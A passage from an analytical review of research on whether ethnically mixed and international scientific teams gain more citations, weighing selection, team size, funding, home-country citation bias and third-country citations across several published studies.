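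The sources disagree about how much of the disadvantage comes from selection. *Ethnic Patterns in Scientific Collaboration* (2014), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of a working paper it issued, attributes most of the effect to the weaker publication records of coauthors who share an ethnic group. But the summary describes the paper's first version, in which adjusting for past records greatly reduced the association between homophily and journal impact factors. For papers with three or four authors, the remaining association was no longer significant. In the revised version, the same adjustment reduced the association by only about 15–20%. For citations to four-author papers, the reduction was 21% in Web of Science and 35% in PubMed.

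The later figures may not measure selection better than the earlier ones. The first version used the average impact factor of each author's earlier journals, while the revised version recorded only whether that average was above the median. The revised version therefore treats an author just above the median the same as one far above it, so its estimate for homophily may include more of the difference between strong and weak researchers. Shared names can also weaken the adjustment, because an author's record may include other people's papers. Web of Science mostly gave initials instead of first names, and Freeman and Huang could distinguish two authors named J. Kim only if the two published in different fields. In PubMed, where the records are more reliable, no association with citations remained significant after the adjustment, which may support this concern.

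### Subfields, papers and five kinds of diversity

AlShebli and colleagues report much larger gains. Their main dataset has 1,045,401 papers with at least two authors, published between 1958 and 2009 in five leading journals in each of 24 subfields. They picked the subfields at random, three from each of eight broad fields, and counted the citations each paper received within five years. They also compared ethnic diversity with diversity of age, gender, discipline and affiliation, using the same index for each.

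The most striking result from AlShebli and colleagues is a correlation of 0.77 between the average ethnic diversity of a subfield's papers and the average number of citations those papers received. Taken at face value, ethnic diversity accounts for 59% of the variation in average citations between subfields ($r^2$ = 0.59). The researchers say this doesn't imply causation, but also suggest that one can "largely predict scientific impact based solely on average ethnic diversity".

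AlShebli and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between ethnic mix and citations across subfields, but the correlation across individual papers within a subfield is much lower. According to the article's supplement, it ranges from 0.00 in drama to 0.20 in history and educational administration, with a median of 0.05, which corresponds to a quarter of one percent of the variation. These figures don't show that ethnic mix is unimportant, because citation counts vary so much from paper to paper that even a worthwhile benefit would produce a low correlation. They do show that the 0.77 mostly reflects other differences between subfields. Drama and nanotechnology, for example, differ in how many papers they publish, how long their reference lists are and how many foreign students they recruit. All of these differences can contribute to the correlation because AlShebli and colleagues used raw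 citations, without dividing by the average for the field. Team size also contributes, since the correlation across subfields fell to between 0.48 and 0.64 when they compared only papers with the same number of authors.

The regressions are more informative because they compare papers within each broad field and hold constant the university's ranking, the authors' earlier citations, the year and the number of authors. Ethnic diversity was the only kind of diversity with a positive and statistically significant coefficient in all eight fields, but its coefficients were seldom the largest. The table shows the additional citations associated with a rise in each index from 0 to 1.

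| Field | Ethnic diversity | Age diversity | Discipline diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and computer science | 7.4 | 0.6 (not significant) | 7.4 (not significant) |
| Health and medicine | 3.0 | 8.5 | 15.1 |
| Business and economics | 5.2 | 15.1 | 6.9 (not significant) |
| Humanities and arts | 4.8 | 19.8 | 31.4 |
| Physics and mathematics | 8.0 | 10.9 | 24.4 |
| Social sciences | 4.4 | 23.2 | 7.0 (not significant) |
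| Chemistry and materials | 4.3 | 11.4 | 25.1 |
| Life and earth sciences | 3.9 | 11.3 | 15.8 |

Age here means years since an author's first paper, grouped by decade, so a professor and a student who write together are a team mixed in age. The coefficient for age diversity is larger than the one for ethnic diversity in seven of the eight fields, and five times as large in the social sciences. A one-unit change may be more unusual for one kind of diversity than for another, so the coefficients don't rank them perfectly. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the title's claim of "preeminence". That claim depends on the correlation across subfields and on ethnic diversity being significant in every field, but a statistically significant coefficient can still be small.

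The published table also seems to contain a mistake. In all eight fields, the constants and their standard errors are identical to two decimal places in the ethnic and age regressions. Regressions with different variables would almost never produce this, so one set of constants was probably copied from the other. The coefficients themselves may well be correct, but they warrant some caution.

### The shuffled baseline

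AlShebli and colleagues then tried to isolate the effect of ethnicity by comparing the real papers with a randomised version. They grouped papers by subfield, year and number of authors, then shuffled the ethnic labels among the authors in each group. Everything else about each paper stayed the same, including its citations and its authors' universities. They repeated the shuffle 1,000 times and averaged the diversity scores.

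The shuffle first served as a test for homophily. Uniform teams were more common in the real data than in the shuffled data, and the difference grew over time because ethnic mixing increased less within teams than in the population of authors. The supplement reports that this holds in all 24 subfields, but the test statistics on its charts have the opposite sign for accounting, marketing, educational administration and ecology, and the one for drama is not significant.

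They then used the shuffle to study citations. In the real data, papers with above-median diversity had more citations than the rest, whatever the year or the number of authors. This mostly remained true when they left out uniform teams. In the shuffled data the gap almost disappeared, and they concluded that the gains in the real data could be attributed to ethnic diversity.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because shuffling the labels also breaks the link between ethnicity and every other cause of citations. Suppose that ethnic mix has no effect on citations, but half the laboratories in a subfield are rich, recruit from all over the world and average 40 citations a paper, while the other half are poor, recruit locally and average 20. Before the shuffle, mixed teams average 40 citations and uniform teams 20. After it, a paper labelled as mixed is equally likely to come from a rich or a poor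 laboratory, so both categories average 30 and the gap disappears. AlShebli and colleagues observed the same pattern, but in this example the laboratories' wealth explains the whole gap.

In the shuffled data, ethnic diversity still goes together with the three characteristics that define the pools. If mixed teams were cited more merely because they were common in highly cited subfields, in recent years or in large teams, the gap would have survived the shuffle. Its disappearance is evidence against only these three explanations. Each paper also keeps its real universities and authors, but these no longer go together with ethnic diversity, so they can't produce a gap between papers labelled as mixed and papers labelled as uniform, even if they produced the original gap.

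Even on this more modest reading, some gap should remain after a shuffle within subfields, because subfields with more mixed teams have more citations and the shuffle should leave that pattern largely intact. Perhaps little remained because the correlation weights all 24 subfields equally, whereas a comparison of papers gives most weight to the largest subfields.

### Matched papers

Matching is the strongest part of the analysis. AlShebli and colleagues sorted papers into bins by year, number of authors, broad field, authors' earlier citations and university ranking, then compared mixed with uniform papers in the same bin. For example, a highly diverse social science paper with four authors from 2000–2004 was compared only with less diverse four-author papers from the same field and period whose authors had similar earlier citations and university rankings.

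Papers in the top tenth for ethnic diversity had 10.63% more citations than papers in the bottom tenth (95% confidence interval 8.10% to 12.38%). The gain was 10.22% between the top and bottom fifths, 4.93% between the top and bottom 30%, 5.14% between the top and bottom 40%, and 3.37% between the top and bottom halves. For a paper with 30 citations, a 10.63% gain is about three extra citations and a 3.37% gain is about one.

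These percentages need careful reading because many papers have exactly the same score. Nearly a quarter of the papers in the matching analysis had a score of 0, so the "bottom tenth" and the "bottom fifth" are the same 45,710 uniform papers. The headline figure therefore compares the most mixed teams with all uniform teams. So many papers also tie at the median that only a third lie above it. The matching analysis covers far fewer papers than the rest of the study, because AlShebli and colleagues kept only papers for which they knew all the matching characteristics. The two sides of the median split total 190,758 papers, or 18% of the main dataset.

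AlShebli and colleagues expected that if diversity caused the gain, the gain would grow with the difference in diversity, and it roughly did. But selection would produce the same pattern. If better-funded laboratories have more mixed teams, the most mixed teams will on average come from the best-funded laboratories. The groups at the extremes are also less alike to begin with. The study's measure of imbalance runs from 0, when two groups have the same mix of characteristics, to 1, when they don't overlap. It is 0.39 for the widest comparison and 0.27 for the median split.

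Matching can only remove the influence of the characteristics on the list, although the article describes it as a way to "establish causality". The most important characteristic missing from the list is whether a paper is international. AlShebli and colleagues kept papers if most of their authors' affiliations were in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada or Australia, so a paper by three people in Boston and one in Beijing stays in the data. Such papers are more likely than domestic ones to have ethnically mixed authors, and international papers are cited more on average.

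Relatively few international papers could produce the whole gain. Suppose ethnicity makes no difference and international papers have 70% more citations than domestic ones, the average advantage Clarivate reports. If 10% of the uniform teams and 26% of the most mixed teams were international, the mixed teams would have about 10.5% more citations. The advantage of international papers is probably smaller among papers with similar authors and universities, in which case the difference in shares would have to be larger. Nobody can tell from the published results how large the difference actually was.

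Some of the matched characteristics are also rather coarse. The matching by field uses the eight broad fields instead of the 24 subfields, so it can pair a nanotechnology paper with one on petroleum engineering, or a cardiology paper with one on nursing. Subfields that are more ethnically mixed have more citations, so some of the gain could come from such pairs, though the shuffled baseline suggests that subfields are not the main cause. Authors' earlier citations are grouped into only three levels, and all papers from 1958 to 1989 share one bin. The university ranking dates from 2017, even for papers published half a century earlier. AlShebli and colleagues report that other choices of bins gave similar results. Using the best-ranked university on each paper instead of the average also made little difference, with gains of 11.33% in the widest comparison and 3.86% at the median.

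The study's largest figure comes from comparing scientists rather than papers. Scientists whose coauthors over the years were in the top tenth for ethnic diversity averaged 47.67% more citations per paper than those in the bottom tenth, and 15.77% more when the split was at the median. AlShebli and colleagues matched scientists by career length, number of collaborators, discipline and university ranking, but not by earlier citations, so the comparison can hardly separate the benefits of having diverse coauthors from the ability to attract them. It is also less representative, because only 16,512 of the 113,883 scientists in the most diverse group had a match.

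A comparison by AlShebli and colleagues counts somewhat against selection. Papers whose authors differed from each other but usually worked within their own groups tended to have more citations than papers whose authors were alike but usually worked across groups. If mixed papers did well only because researchers with varied networks are better researchers, one would expect the second kind to do at least as well. But the comparison uses simple averages, without matching for team size or anything else, so it carries less weight than the matched results.

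### Ethnic and international teams in political science

Zhu and Cheng's study allows a direct comparison between ethnic mix and international coauthorship. They collected 211,425 political science articles from 1970 to 2020 and removed journals that mostly published short commentary. Their regressions cover 68,558 articles, mostly from 2007 onwards, because they also wanted to study gender and Web of Science did not consistently record first names before then. They controlled for the journal's prestige, the authors' earlier citations and output, the prestige of their institutions, team size, the number of references, and the article's age and topic.

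The outcome is the logarithm to base 10 of citations plus one, so a coefficient $b$ corresponds to a percentage difference of about

$$100 \times (10^b - 1)$$

The coefficient was 0.016 for ethnically mixed teams, or 3.8% more citations, and 0.088 for international teams, or 22.5% more. The association with citations was therefore about six times as large for international teams as for ethnically mixed ones. This makes it more likely that unrecorded international papers account for part of AlShebli and colleagues' 10.63%, although political science may differ from the natural sciences.

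The 3.8% may be slightly misleading. Zhu and Cheng's comparison group includes many single-author articles, all of which they counted as neither mixed nor international. They adjust for the number of authors but assume that each additional author makes the same difference. If going from one author to two matters more than going from two to three, part of the benefit of having any coauthor will look like a benefit of having a mixed or international team. On the other hand, adjusting for journal prestige probably leads them to understate the total advantage, as in Smith and colleagues' comparison within journals, because they found mixed teams to be more common in better journals.

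An article by an American with an English surname and a colleague with a German one counts as ethnically mixed. In *Political Analysis*, a leading methods journal, 54% of coauthored articles had ethnically mixed teams, and the most common combination was Anglo-Saxon and European. A citation advantage for such teams is weak evidence about teams whose members grew up in very different societies.

Zhu and Cheng call collaboration across groups "a potent cure for the citation gap" that minority scholars face. Articles led by Asian, Slavic, Hispanic, African or Jewish authors had fewer citations than those led by Anglo-Saxon authors in similar journals on the same topics. Zhu and Cheng acknowledge that they did not measure research quality, so their model can't separate the effect of better work from the audience effect.

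Their estimates don't support their further claim that the impact of such collaboration becomes negligible at the ten most prestigious universities. For articles whose first author worked at one of these universities, the coefficient for ethnically mixed teams was 0.05, or about 12% more citations, compared with 0.02 across all universities. It was less statistically significant only because the sample was much smaller, at 5,249 articles. If anything, the advantage was larger at these universities, which counts somewhat against the idea that mixed teams do well merely because prestigious universities have more of them. The coefficient for international teams did fall, from 0.09 to 0.05.

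The benefit of an international team also depended on where the partners worked. Teams that combined authors from the global North (mostly rich countries) and the global South had only 6.4% more citations than domestic teams, instead of 22.5%. That gap remained after adjustments for journal, topic and the authors' earlier citations, so weaker past records are unlikely to explain all of it.

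## Selection, team size and funding

International papers can average more citations than domestic ones even if having a foreign coauthor has no effect on citations. Suppose a field has 100 papers by strong authors, with 20 citations each, and 100 by ordinary authors, with 10 each. If 40% of the strong authors' papers are international but only 10% of the ordinary authors' papers are, international papers average 18 citations and domestic papers average 14.

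| | International papers | Domestic papers | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong authors | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Ordinary authors | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Average citations | 18 | 14 | |

International papers average (40 × 20 + 10 × 10) / 50 = 18 citations, and domestic papers average (60 × 20 + 90 × 10) / 150 = 14. The 29% advantage arises only because strong authors wrote 80% of the international papers and 40% of the domestic ones. If $q$ is the share of papers by strong authors and $c$ is citations per paper, the gap from selection alone is

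$$(q_{\text{int}} - q_{\text{dom}})(c_{\text{strong}} - c_{\text{ordinary}})$$

which here is 0.4 × 10 = 4 citations.

Selection alone would have to be quite strong to produce the 70% advantage that Clarivate reports. With the same publishing habits, strong authors would need about 68 citations per paper, nearly seven times as many as ordinary authors. If they had only twice as many, the advantage would be only 45%, even if ordinary authors never wrote with foreign coauthors. Some researchers have seven times as many citations per paper as others, so selection could still explain the whole advantage.

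In the example, the gap disappears when strong authors' international papers are compared with strong authors' domestic papers. Studies of real papers attempt a similar comparison by holding constant the other differences between international and domestic work.

### Team size and self-citation

International teams tend to be larger, and larger teams collect more citations. Larivière, Sugimoto and colleagues (2014), in *Team size matters*, compared team size and field-normalised citations in 32.5 million papers from 1900 to 2011. Impact rose with the number of authors throughout the period. It also rose with the number of institutional addresses and countries from 1973, when the database began recording addresses consistently.

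Papers with three authors had twice the world average impact in 1919, but by 2009 only papers with more than 21 authors did. Some of this change is arithmetic, because larger teams raise the average against which three-author papers are measured. A fair comparison therefore needs papers from the same year and with the same team size.

Larivière and colleagues plotted impact against the numbers of authors, addresses and countries separately. A paper from six countries usually has at least six authors, so the rise in impact with more countries could be due just to having more authors.

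Larivière and colleagues ruled out self-citation as the whole explanation. Impact still rose with the number of countries after they removed self-citations, which they counted as citations from later papers by any of a paper's own authors. In the social sciences and humanities, self-citations raised the scores of papers with 25 authors by about 20%. The gain in the natural and medical sciences was much smaller, and papers with fewer than five authors had none. Larivière and colleagues also cite van Raan (1998), who found that self-citation did not explain the higher impact of international papers in Dutch astronomy.

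Very large teams are too rare for their self-citations to matter much overall. In 2011, papers with 21 or more authors made up about 0.5% of the natural and medical literature, while international papers made up 22.7%. However, removing self-citations does not remove the rest of the audience effect.

Domestic collaboration also has some of the citation advantage seen in international collaboration. *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022), a literature review, describes a study by Katz and Hicks (1997) of half a million British publications. International collaboration was associated with 1.6 extra citations and domestic collaboration with 0.75. *Collaboration Diversity and Scientific Impact* (2018) compared teams with equal numbers of authors, from one to six, and found that institutional diversity correlated with a paper's chance of ranking in the top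 10% by citations. International papers nearly always involve at least two institutions, so part of their advantage may come from collaboration between institutions rather than between countries.

In some American data, team size accounts for the whole advantage. *Why and Wherefore of Increased Scientific Collaboration* (Freeman, Ganguli and Murciano-Goroff, 2014) covers papers with at least one American author in particle physics, nanotechnology and biotechnology. International papers had more citations than domestic collaborations only in biotechnology. Among papers with the same number of coauthors, the international ones had fewer citations in all three fields.

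This result may not apply to other countries, since the United States had the smallest advantage in Pohl's comparison at equal team size. In China in particular, the larger size of international teams is unlikely to explain their wide citation lead. *Academic collaboration rates and citation associations vary substantially between countries and fields* compares ten countries and finds that larger teams have higher citation impact almost everywhere, but that the association is much weaker in China.

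### Stronger authors

Selection can explain a higher impact of international papers only if researchers with better records write more of them. Abramo, D'Angelo and Solazzi tested this in *The relationship between scientists' research performance and the degree of internationalization* (2011), using the 2001 to 2005 papers of 21,504 scientists at Italian universities. A scientist's number of international papers correlated with total output at 0.65 and with average field-normalised citations at 0.38.

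The correlation with output is partly automatic. If every paper had a one in five chance of being international, a scientist with two papers would have a 36% chance of at least one international paper, and a scientist with twenty a 99% chance. The share of a scientist's papers that are international doesn't have this problem, and its correlations were lower, at 0.35 with output and 0.29 with average citations.

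Abramo and colleagues treat performance as the cause and collaboration as the result, but the same correlations would appear if collaboration improved performance. The scientists' averages include their international papers, so if foreign partners brought extra readers, scientists with many such partners would have higher averages even without being better to begin with.

*International Research Collaboration Among Top Performers* (2025) models the international share of researchers' coauthored papers and, for researchers with at least ten such papers, explains more than a third of the variation. It attributes high shares chiefly to a "long accumulation of scientific and network capital". But foreign coauthors are part of a researcher's network capital, so earlier international collaboration may have helped build the capital that predicts a high share.

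Kato and Ando (2013), in *Empirical analysis on factors associated with international scientific collaboration*, separated each author's international and domestic papers. They assigned each of 188,081 papers from leading chemistry journals between 1985 and 2005 to its corresponding author, and divided its citations by the average for its year. International papers had no citation advantage in the full sample, but they did in three of the four countries they examined separately.

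| Country of corresponding author | Domestic papers | International papers |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Japan | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| China | 1.16 | 1.24 |
| United States | 1.16 | 1.14 |
| All 87 countries | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Americans led 39% of the domestic papers but only 21% of the international ones. Because American-led papers were cited more than average, they raised the domestic average more than the international one, which hid a citation advantage for international papers.

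Kato and Ando then compared the international and domestic papers of the 9,301 authors who had published both. The international papers had significantly more citations, so the authors' general ability can't explain the whole difference. Kato and Ando suggest that international work brings "some kind of 'bonus'". They report a significance test but not the size of the difference, which looks modest in their table. The bonus could also come from the choice of projects, if chemists kept their best ideas for foreign partners.

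Their data also allow a cleaner test of selection than the Italian study, because they compared authors by their domestic papers alone. With output held constant, the odds of also having an international paper were only about 4% higher for an author whose domestic papers scored 2 than for one whose domestic papers scored 1. Each additional domestic paper raised the odds by about 14%. Productive chemists were thus more likely to have foreign coauthors, but highly cited chemists only slightly so. Selection may be stronger in chemistry as a whole, since a sample from leading journals contains few weak authors.

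### Funding

Grants can both select able researchers and help them do better work. Funders pick strong applicants, give them money and sometimes require them to find foreign partners, so the resulting papers can differ from ordinary domestic papers in all three respects. In *Are internationally co-authored journal articles better quality?*, the preprint of their study of UK papers, Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022) discuss better funding as a rival explanation for the citation advantage and cite evidence that better-funded American researchers have wider networks of collaborators.

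To isolate the effect of requiring foreign partners, one would compare papers from grants that require them with papers from equally large national grants to equally strong applicants. *The relative influences of government funding and international collaboration on citation impact* (2017) comes closest, but it uses national totals. Its regressions predict a country's number of highly cited papers from its international collaboration and government spending on research. One additional international paper was associated with 0.16 additional papers in the top 10% by citations. Spending had no significant association with the number of papers in the top 10% and a slightly negative association with the number in the top 1%.

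These figures don't show that foreign partners matter more than money. One paper in ten ranks in the top 10% by definition, so an additional paper of any kind would be expected to add 0.1 papers to that group. Countries with many researchers produce more papers of every kind, and the regressions adjust for the year but not for total output. The number of international papers may therefore partly measure the size of a country's research system. National spending figures also don't show how much money funded a particular paper, or whether the grant required a foreign partner.

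### Matched papers and recent regressions

Matching can deal with several differences at once. Fan, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Does the author's collaboration mode lead to papers' different citation impacts?*, applied propensity score matching to papers from three subfields of computer science. This method first estimates the probability that a paper is international from its measured characteristics $x$:

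$$e(x) = \Pr(\text{international} \mid x)$$

Matching then compares international papers with domestic papers that had a similar probability of being international. In the worked example, that probability is 0.4 for every paper by a strong author and 0.1 for every paper by an ordinary one. Matching would therefore compare strong authors with strong authors and correctly find no benefit.

In computer science, international papers still had more citations than matched domestic papers, especially if they involved more than two countries. Fan and colleagues also found that domestic papers by several organisations had fewer citations than those by a single organisation. This counts against the idea that any outside partner would do as well as a foreign one, at least in this field. But as with AlShebli and colleagues' matched papers, some of the gap may be due to selection, if the international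 authors were more talented or better funded in ways not recorded in the data.

Two recent regressions give conflicting results on whether international papers have an advantage. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Do more heads imply better performance?*, analysed 141,550 papers from the PLOS journals, mostly in medicine and biology. International teams still had more citations after controls that included team size, the diversity of institutions, field, year, and the experience and earlier output of the authors who designed the research.

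*Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* (2026) adjusted for team size and the team's reputation and found that international papers had about 16% fewer citations over five years than comparable domestic ones. The regression coefficient for international collaboration was −0.169 on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to a citation ratio of $e^{-0.169}$, or 0.84. International papers also had about 28% lower odds of reaching the top 1%.

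When studies control for team size and some measure of authors' standing, the estimates range from 16% fewer citations to 22.5% more, the higher figure being Zhu and Cheng's for political science. Differences between fields could explain some of this range, and so could the choice of controls, because some controls may remove from the estimates benefits that foreign partners bring.

### When a control removes too much

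A control is meant to remove differences that existed before the collaboration. Team size and reputation are often partly results of it. Suppose a laboratory of three people invites two foreign partners. Each extra author adds 1.5 citations through labour or contacts, while the difficulty of working across borders costs the paper 1 citation. The total effect of the invitation is

$$\underbrace{2 \times 1.5}_{\text{larger team}} - \underbrace{1}_{\text{distance}} = 2$$

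so the paper gains 2 citations. But a comparison with domestic papers by five authors would show a loss of 1.

Both figures are correct, but the relevant one depends on what the laboratory would otherwise have done. It lost 1 if it could have found two equally useful partners at home, but gained 2 if it would have worked alone. The results from Freeman and colleagues can therefore be true even if American teams did not lose citations by inviting foreigners.

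Comparing teams of equal size can mislead, even as a guide to choosing between foreign and local partners. A five-author team from one country may have formed because an ambitious project needed five people, while a team of the same size from two countries may be two small groups that combined for an ordinary project. Holding team size constant would then compare ambitious domestic projects with ordinary international ones, making foreign partners look less useful than they are.

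Adjusting for reputation can cause a similar problem. An eminent foreign partner raises the whole team's reputation, so the adjustment removes some of that partner's contribution from the estimate. *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* also controls for whether a paper's novelty lies in its theory, method or results. If international teams gained citations by producing more of the kinds of novelty that other researchers like to cite, the estimated effect of international collaboration would exclude that gain.

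In an analysis of expert scores from the UK's 2014 assessment, international authorship was a significant predictor of the highest scores in only four of 36 fields. Thelwall and colleagues caution that the regression included many other variables that could have weakened the role of international authorship.

Comparing papers by the same author can also miss benefits that build up over a career. In the worked case, suppose the strong authors began with 15 citations per paper and reached 20 only because of what they learned from foreign partners. They now use those skills in all their work, so their domestic papers also average 20. Comparing their international and domestic papers would show no gap, although collaboration had raised their citations by a third.

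Some evidence supports such lasting benefits. *Co-evolution of the global research collaboration network and the performance of nations* (2026) cites Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that even indirect foreign ties, through domestic coauthors with international contacts, increased junior researchers' output and citations. The chemistry data are also consistent with lasting benefits, since chemists with international papers had slightly more citations for their domestic ones. Kato and Ando acknowledge that these chemists may have learned from their foreign partners or may have been better from the start.

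A partial remedy is to measure authors' records before their first international paper, which would separate the strength they brought to the collaboration from what they gained through it. This would not solve the problem of team size, because a project has no team until its authors decide whom to work with. It also would not show which ideas they kept for foreign partners. That would require an event outside the researchers' control that changes who can work together, such as a war that cuts contact between countries.

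## Where the extra citations come from

Even without such an event, researchers can use the addresses listed on citing papers to count how many of an international paper's citations come from its authors' countries and how many come from elsewhere. The audience effect and better research should produce different patterns in these counts.

Suppose countries A and B have 1,000 researchers each and the rest of the world has 8,000. In every country, 0.5% of researchers cite a given paper from home and 0.1% cite a given foreign paper. A paper from A then gets 5 citations from A, 1 from B and 8 from the rest of the world, or 14 in total. An equally good paper with authors in both countries gets 5 citations from B instead of 1, because researchers there treat it as a home paper. Its total is 18, which is 29% higher, and all the extra citations come from B.

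A better paper would gain citations everywhere. If the joint paper were good enough to raise every citation rate by a quarter, it would also get 10 citations from the rest of the world instead of 8.

| | From A | From B | From the rest of the world | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper from A | 5 | 1 | 8 | 14 |
| Equally good joint paper | 5 | 5 | 8 | 18 |
| Better joint paper | 6.25 | 6.25 | 10 | 22.5 |

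Citations from third countries therefore distinguish better work from the audience effect, because better work raises them above 8 and the audience effect does not. They also exclude most self-citations, because the authors work in A and B.

If the partner country has $N$ researchers, who cite home papers at rate $h$ and foreign papers at rate $f$, the gain from the audience effect is

$$N(h - f)$$

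which here is 1,000 × (0.005 − 0.001) = 4. A partner therefore adds more readers if its research community is large or strongly prefers its own work.

### How strongly countries favour their own papers

The rates in the example are invented, but real ones can be worked out from Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger*. They analysed citations to 3.75 million articles that 461 leading journals published between 2000 and 2021. If borders made no difference, a country that writes 15% of the world's papers would supply about 15% of the citations to any country's work, including its own. They define home bias as the excess over that benchmark:

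$$\text{home bias} = \frac{\text{citations from home}}{\text{all citations received}} - \frac{\text{home papers}}{\text{all papers}}$$

The last column of the table shows their figures as the ratio $h/f$, which compares how often home and foreign papers cite a country's work. The ratio is 5 in the example.

| Country | Share of citations from home | Share of the world's papers (calculated) | Home bias in percentage points | Home rate divided by foreign rate (calculated) |
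|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 57.2% | 14.9% | 42.3 | 7.6 |
| India | 26.8% | 3.6% | 23.2 | 9.8 |
| Iran | 24.8% | 1.6% | 23.2 | about 20 |
| United States | 37.1% | 21.2% | 15.9 | 2.2 |

China has the largest home bias in percentage points, but Iran has by far the largest as a ratio. This helps explain an apparent conflict with Lancho Barrantes and colleagues, who found in a study of citation flows that China and the United States favoured their own papers least. They divided citations by the number of citing papers, which is closer to the ratio than to the percentage-point difference.

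These ratios give a rough estimate of how large the audience effect could be. If a paper from a small country has 100 foreign citations, and all foreign countries cite it at the same rate, about 21 come from the United States and 15 from China. Adding an American coauthor would raise the 21 to about 46, a gain of 25, if American researchers then treated the paper as American. On the same assumption, adding a Chinese coauthor would raise the 15 to about 114, a gain of 99.

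The Chinese figure is surely too high, because a joint paper is only partly Chinese and the home share includes researchers' citations of their own work. Countries also specialise, so some home citations come from papers on topics that are popular locally. Still, the audience effect could plausibly explain the whole 70% advantage that Clarivate reports for some partnerships, though probably not for those with Americans.

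Some of these extra citations may also mean little. Qiu and colleagues found that in countries with a strong home bias, home citations were less likely than foreign ones to come from papers on the same topic. They suspect that some home citations are meant to please colleagues, referees or editors.

### Citations from third countries

In a study of citation gains between partner countries, Lancho-Barrantes and colleagues found that collaborating with a country brings more citations from it. This is consistent with the audience effect, but better papers would also gain citations from partner countries. Their earlier study of citation flows counted citations from partner countries and third countries separately. It covered the 20 countries that produced the most papers in 2004 and counted citations to those papers from 2005 to 2007.

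For any one of these countries, international papers averaged 1.9 citations from home, 2.9 from partner countries and 3.9 from third countries. The 3.9 alone was higher than the average number of citations that domestic papers received from all foreign countries. This comparison puts international papers at a disadvantage because it leaves out their citations from partner countries. In the worked example, the paper from A has 9 foreign citations, including 1 from B, while the equally good joint paper has only 8 from third countries. If the audience effect were the only cause, international papers would therefore have had slightly fewer citations in this comparison.

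Lancho Barrantes and colleagues report that international papers had over 110% more foreign citations than domestic papers, which implies about 3.2 per domestic paper. By this rough estimate, third countries supplied at least 0.7 of the 3.6 extra foreign citations, or about a fifth. The true share is higher, because some of the 3.2 came from countries that would have been partners on an international paper. If a third of the 3.2 did, third countries and partner countries each supplied about half of the extra citations.

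Even the half of the extra citations that came from partner countries may not be due to the audience effect, since researchers there would also cite a better paper more. But citations from home rose much less than citations from abroad, which is hard to explain by quality alone because a better paper should gain citations at home too. Home citations may have risen less because an international paper has fewer authors in each country than a domestic paper by a team of the same size, so fewer people there know an author.

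The third-country advantage was large for Russia, China and Poland but small for Switzerland, the Netherlands, Canada and the United States. Selection could produce this pattern if the Russian researchers with foreign coauthors were those whose work was already known abroad. The study also used raw citation counts, so differences in field or team size could account for some of the advantage.

Wang, Frietsch and colleagues (2024), in *International collaboration leading to high citations*, also separated citations from the authors' own countries from foreign citations, across many fields and ten years. International papers received significantly more foreign citations than domestic papers did. Wang and colleagues argue that this "strongly implies" higher quality, especially since excluding the authors' countries leaves fewer potential readers for an international paper than for a domestic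 one.

They also found a home country effect. Citations from the authors' own countries grew faster than foreign citations, and the gap widened over time. This weakens the objection by Wagner and colleagues that an audience effect should fade as a paper becomes generally known. A comparison that counts citations for four years should therefore include less of the home country effect than one that counts them for fifteen.

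However, home citations can grow faster than foreign ones without researchers increasingly preferring local work. In a country whose research output is expanding quickly, such as China, the number of papers that could cite a local author rises every year. Home citations would then grow faster even if the home and foreign citation rates never changed.

### Prestige and third-country citations

Third-country citations rule out a pure audience effect only if researchers in third countries judge papers on their merits. Suppose B is a prestigious country, and researchers elsewhere cite any paper with an author there at a rate of 0.125% instead of 0.1%. The equally good joint paper would then get 10 citations from the rest of the world, the same as the better paper in the table. Lancho Barrantes and colleagues allow for this possibility when they attribute the general advantage of international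 papers to "greater quality or prestige".

The audience effect in a partner country can also lead to citations from third countries. For example, a researcher in Brazil may find a Polish-American paper in the reference list of an American one and cite it. Topic is another possible cause. Price (2022), in *Why Do Papers from International Collaborations Get More Citations*, reports that international papers in library and information science dealt with newer themes, such as artificial intelligence and social media, while domestic papers concentrated on established ones, such as academic libraries. Newer themes may attract readers everywhere, whether or not the individual papers are better.

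Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, tested whether researchers favour particular countries. They used 39.35 million papers from 95 countries, published between 2000 and 2022, and removed self-citations. Their model predicts how many citations the papers from one city give to the papers from another:

$$\text{expected citations} = k \times g \times \frac{P_1 \times P_2}{D^{\beta}} \times \theta \times C$$

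Here $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the numbers of papers from the two cities, $D$ is the distance between them, and $g$ adjusts for the time since publication. The term $\theta$ measures how much papers from the cited city attract citations in general, for reasons including quality and reputation. The term $C$ is the citing country's preference for the cited country, and $k$ sets the overall level.

Most countries preferred to cite their own papers. Other countries also tended to favour American papers and to cite Chinese papers less than the model otherwise predicted. This bias against Chinese papers weakened over time but persisted on average. Chinese researchers strongly tended to cite American work, while American researchers had almost no tendency to cite Chinese work. Doubling the distance reduced expected international citations by only about 1% (the distance coefficient $\beta$ was at most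 about 0.02), compared with a 28% reduction for coauthorship in 2022 ($\beta = 0.48$).

The finding of a home preference is more secure than the finding that everyone undercites China. If all countries cite Chinese papers less than expected, the model can fit this with a low $\theta$ for every Chinese city or a low $C$ for China in every citing country. Both predict exactly the same citations, so the data can't show which is correct. How the model divides the shortfall between them depends on the researchers' prior assumptions about how much each term varies. An apparent general preference for American papers is ambiguous in the same way, since American papers could be better. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their country effects may be "disparities" with causes other than bias.

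Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025) make a stricter comparison in *Who stands on the shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants*. They compared 6,905 articles by leading chemists in Chinese laboratories with 9,287 by leading chemists in other countries outside the United States. The matched articles appeared in the same journal and year and had similar numbers of authors and of citations from outside the United States. For each article, they used a search algorithm to find later American papers on closely related topics and checked whether those papers cited it.

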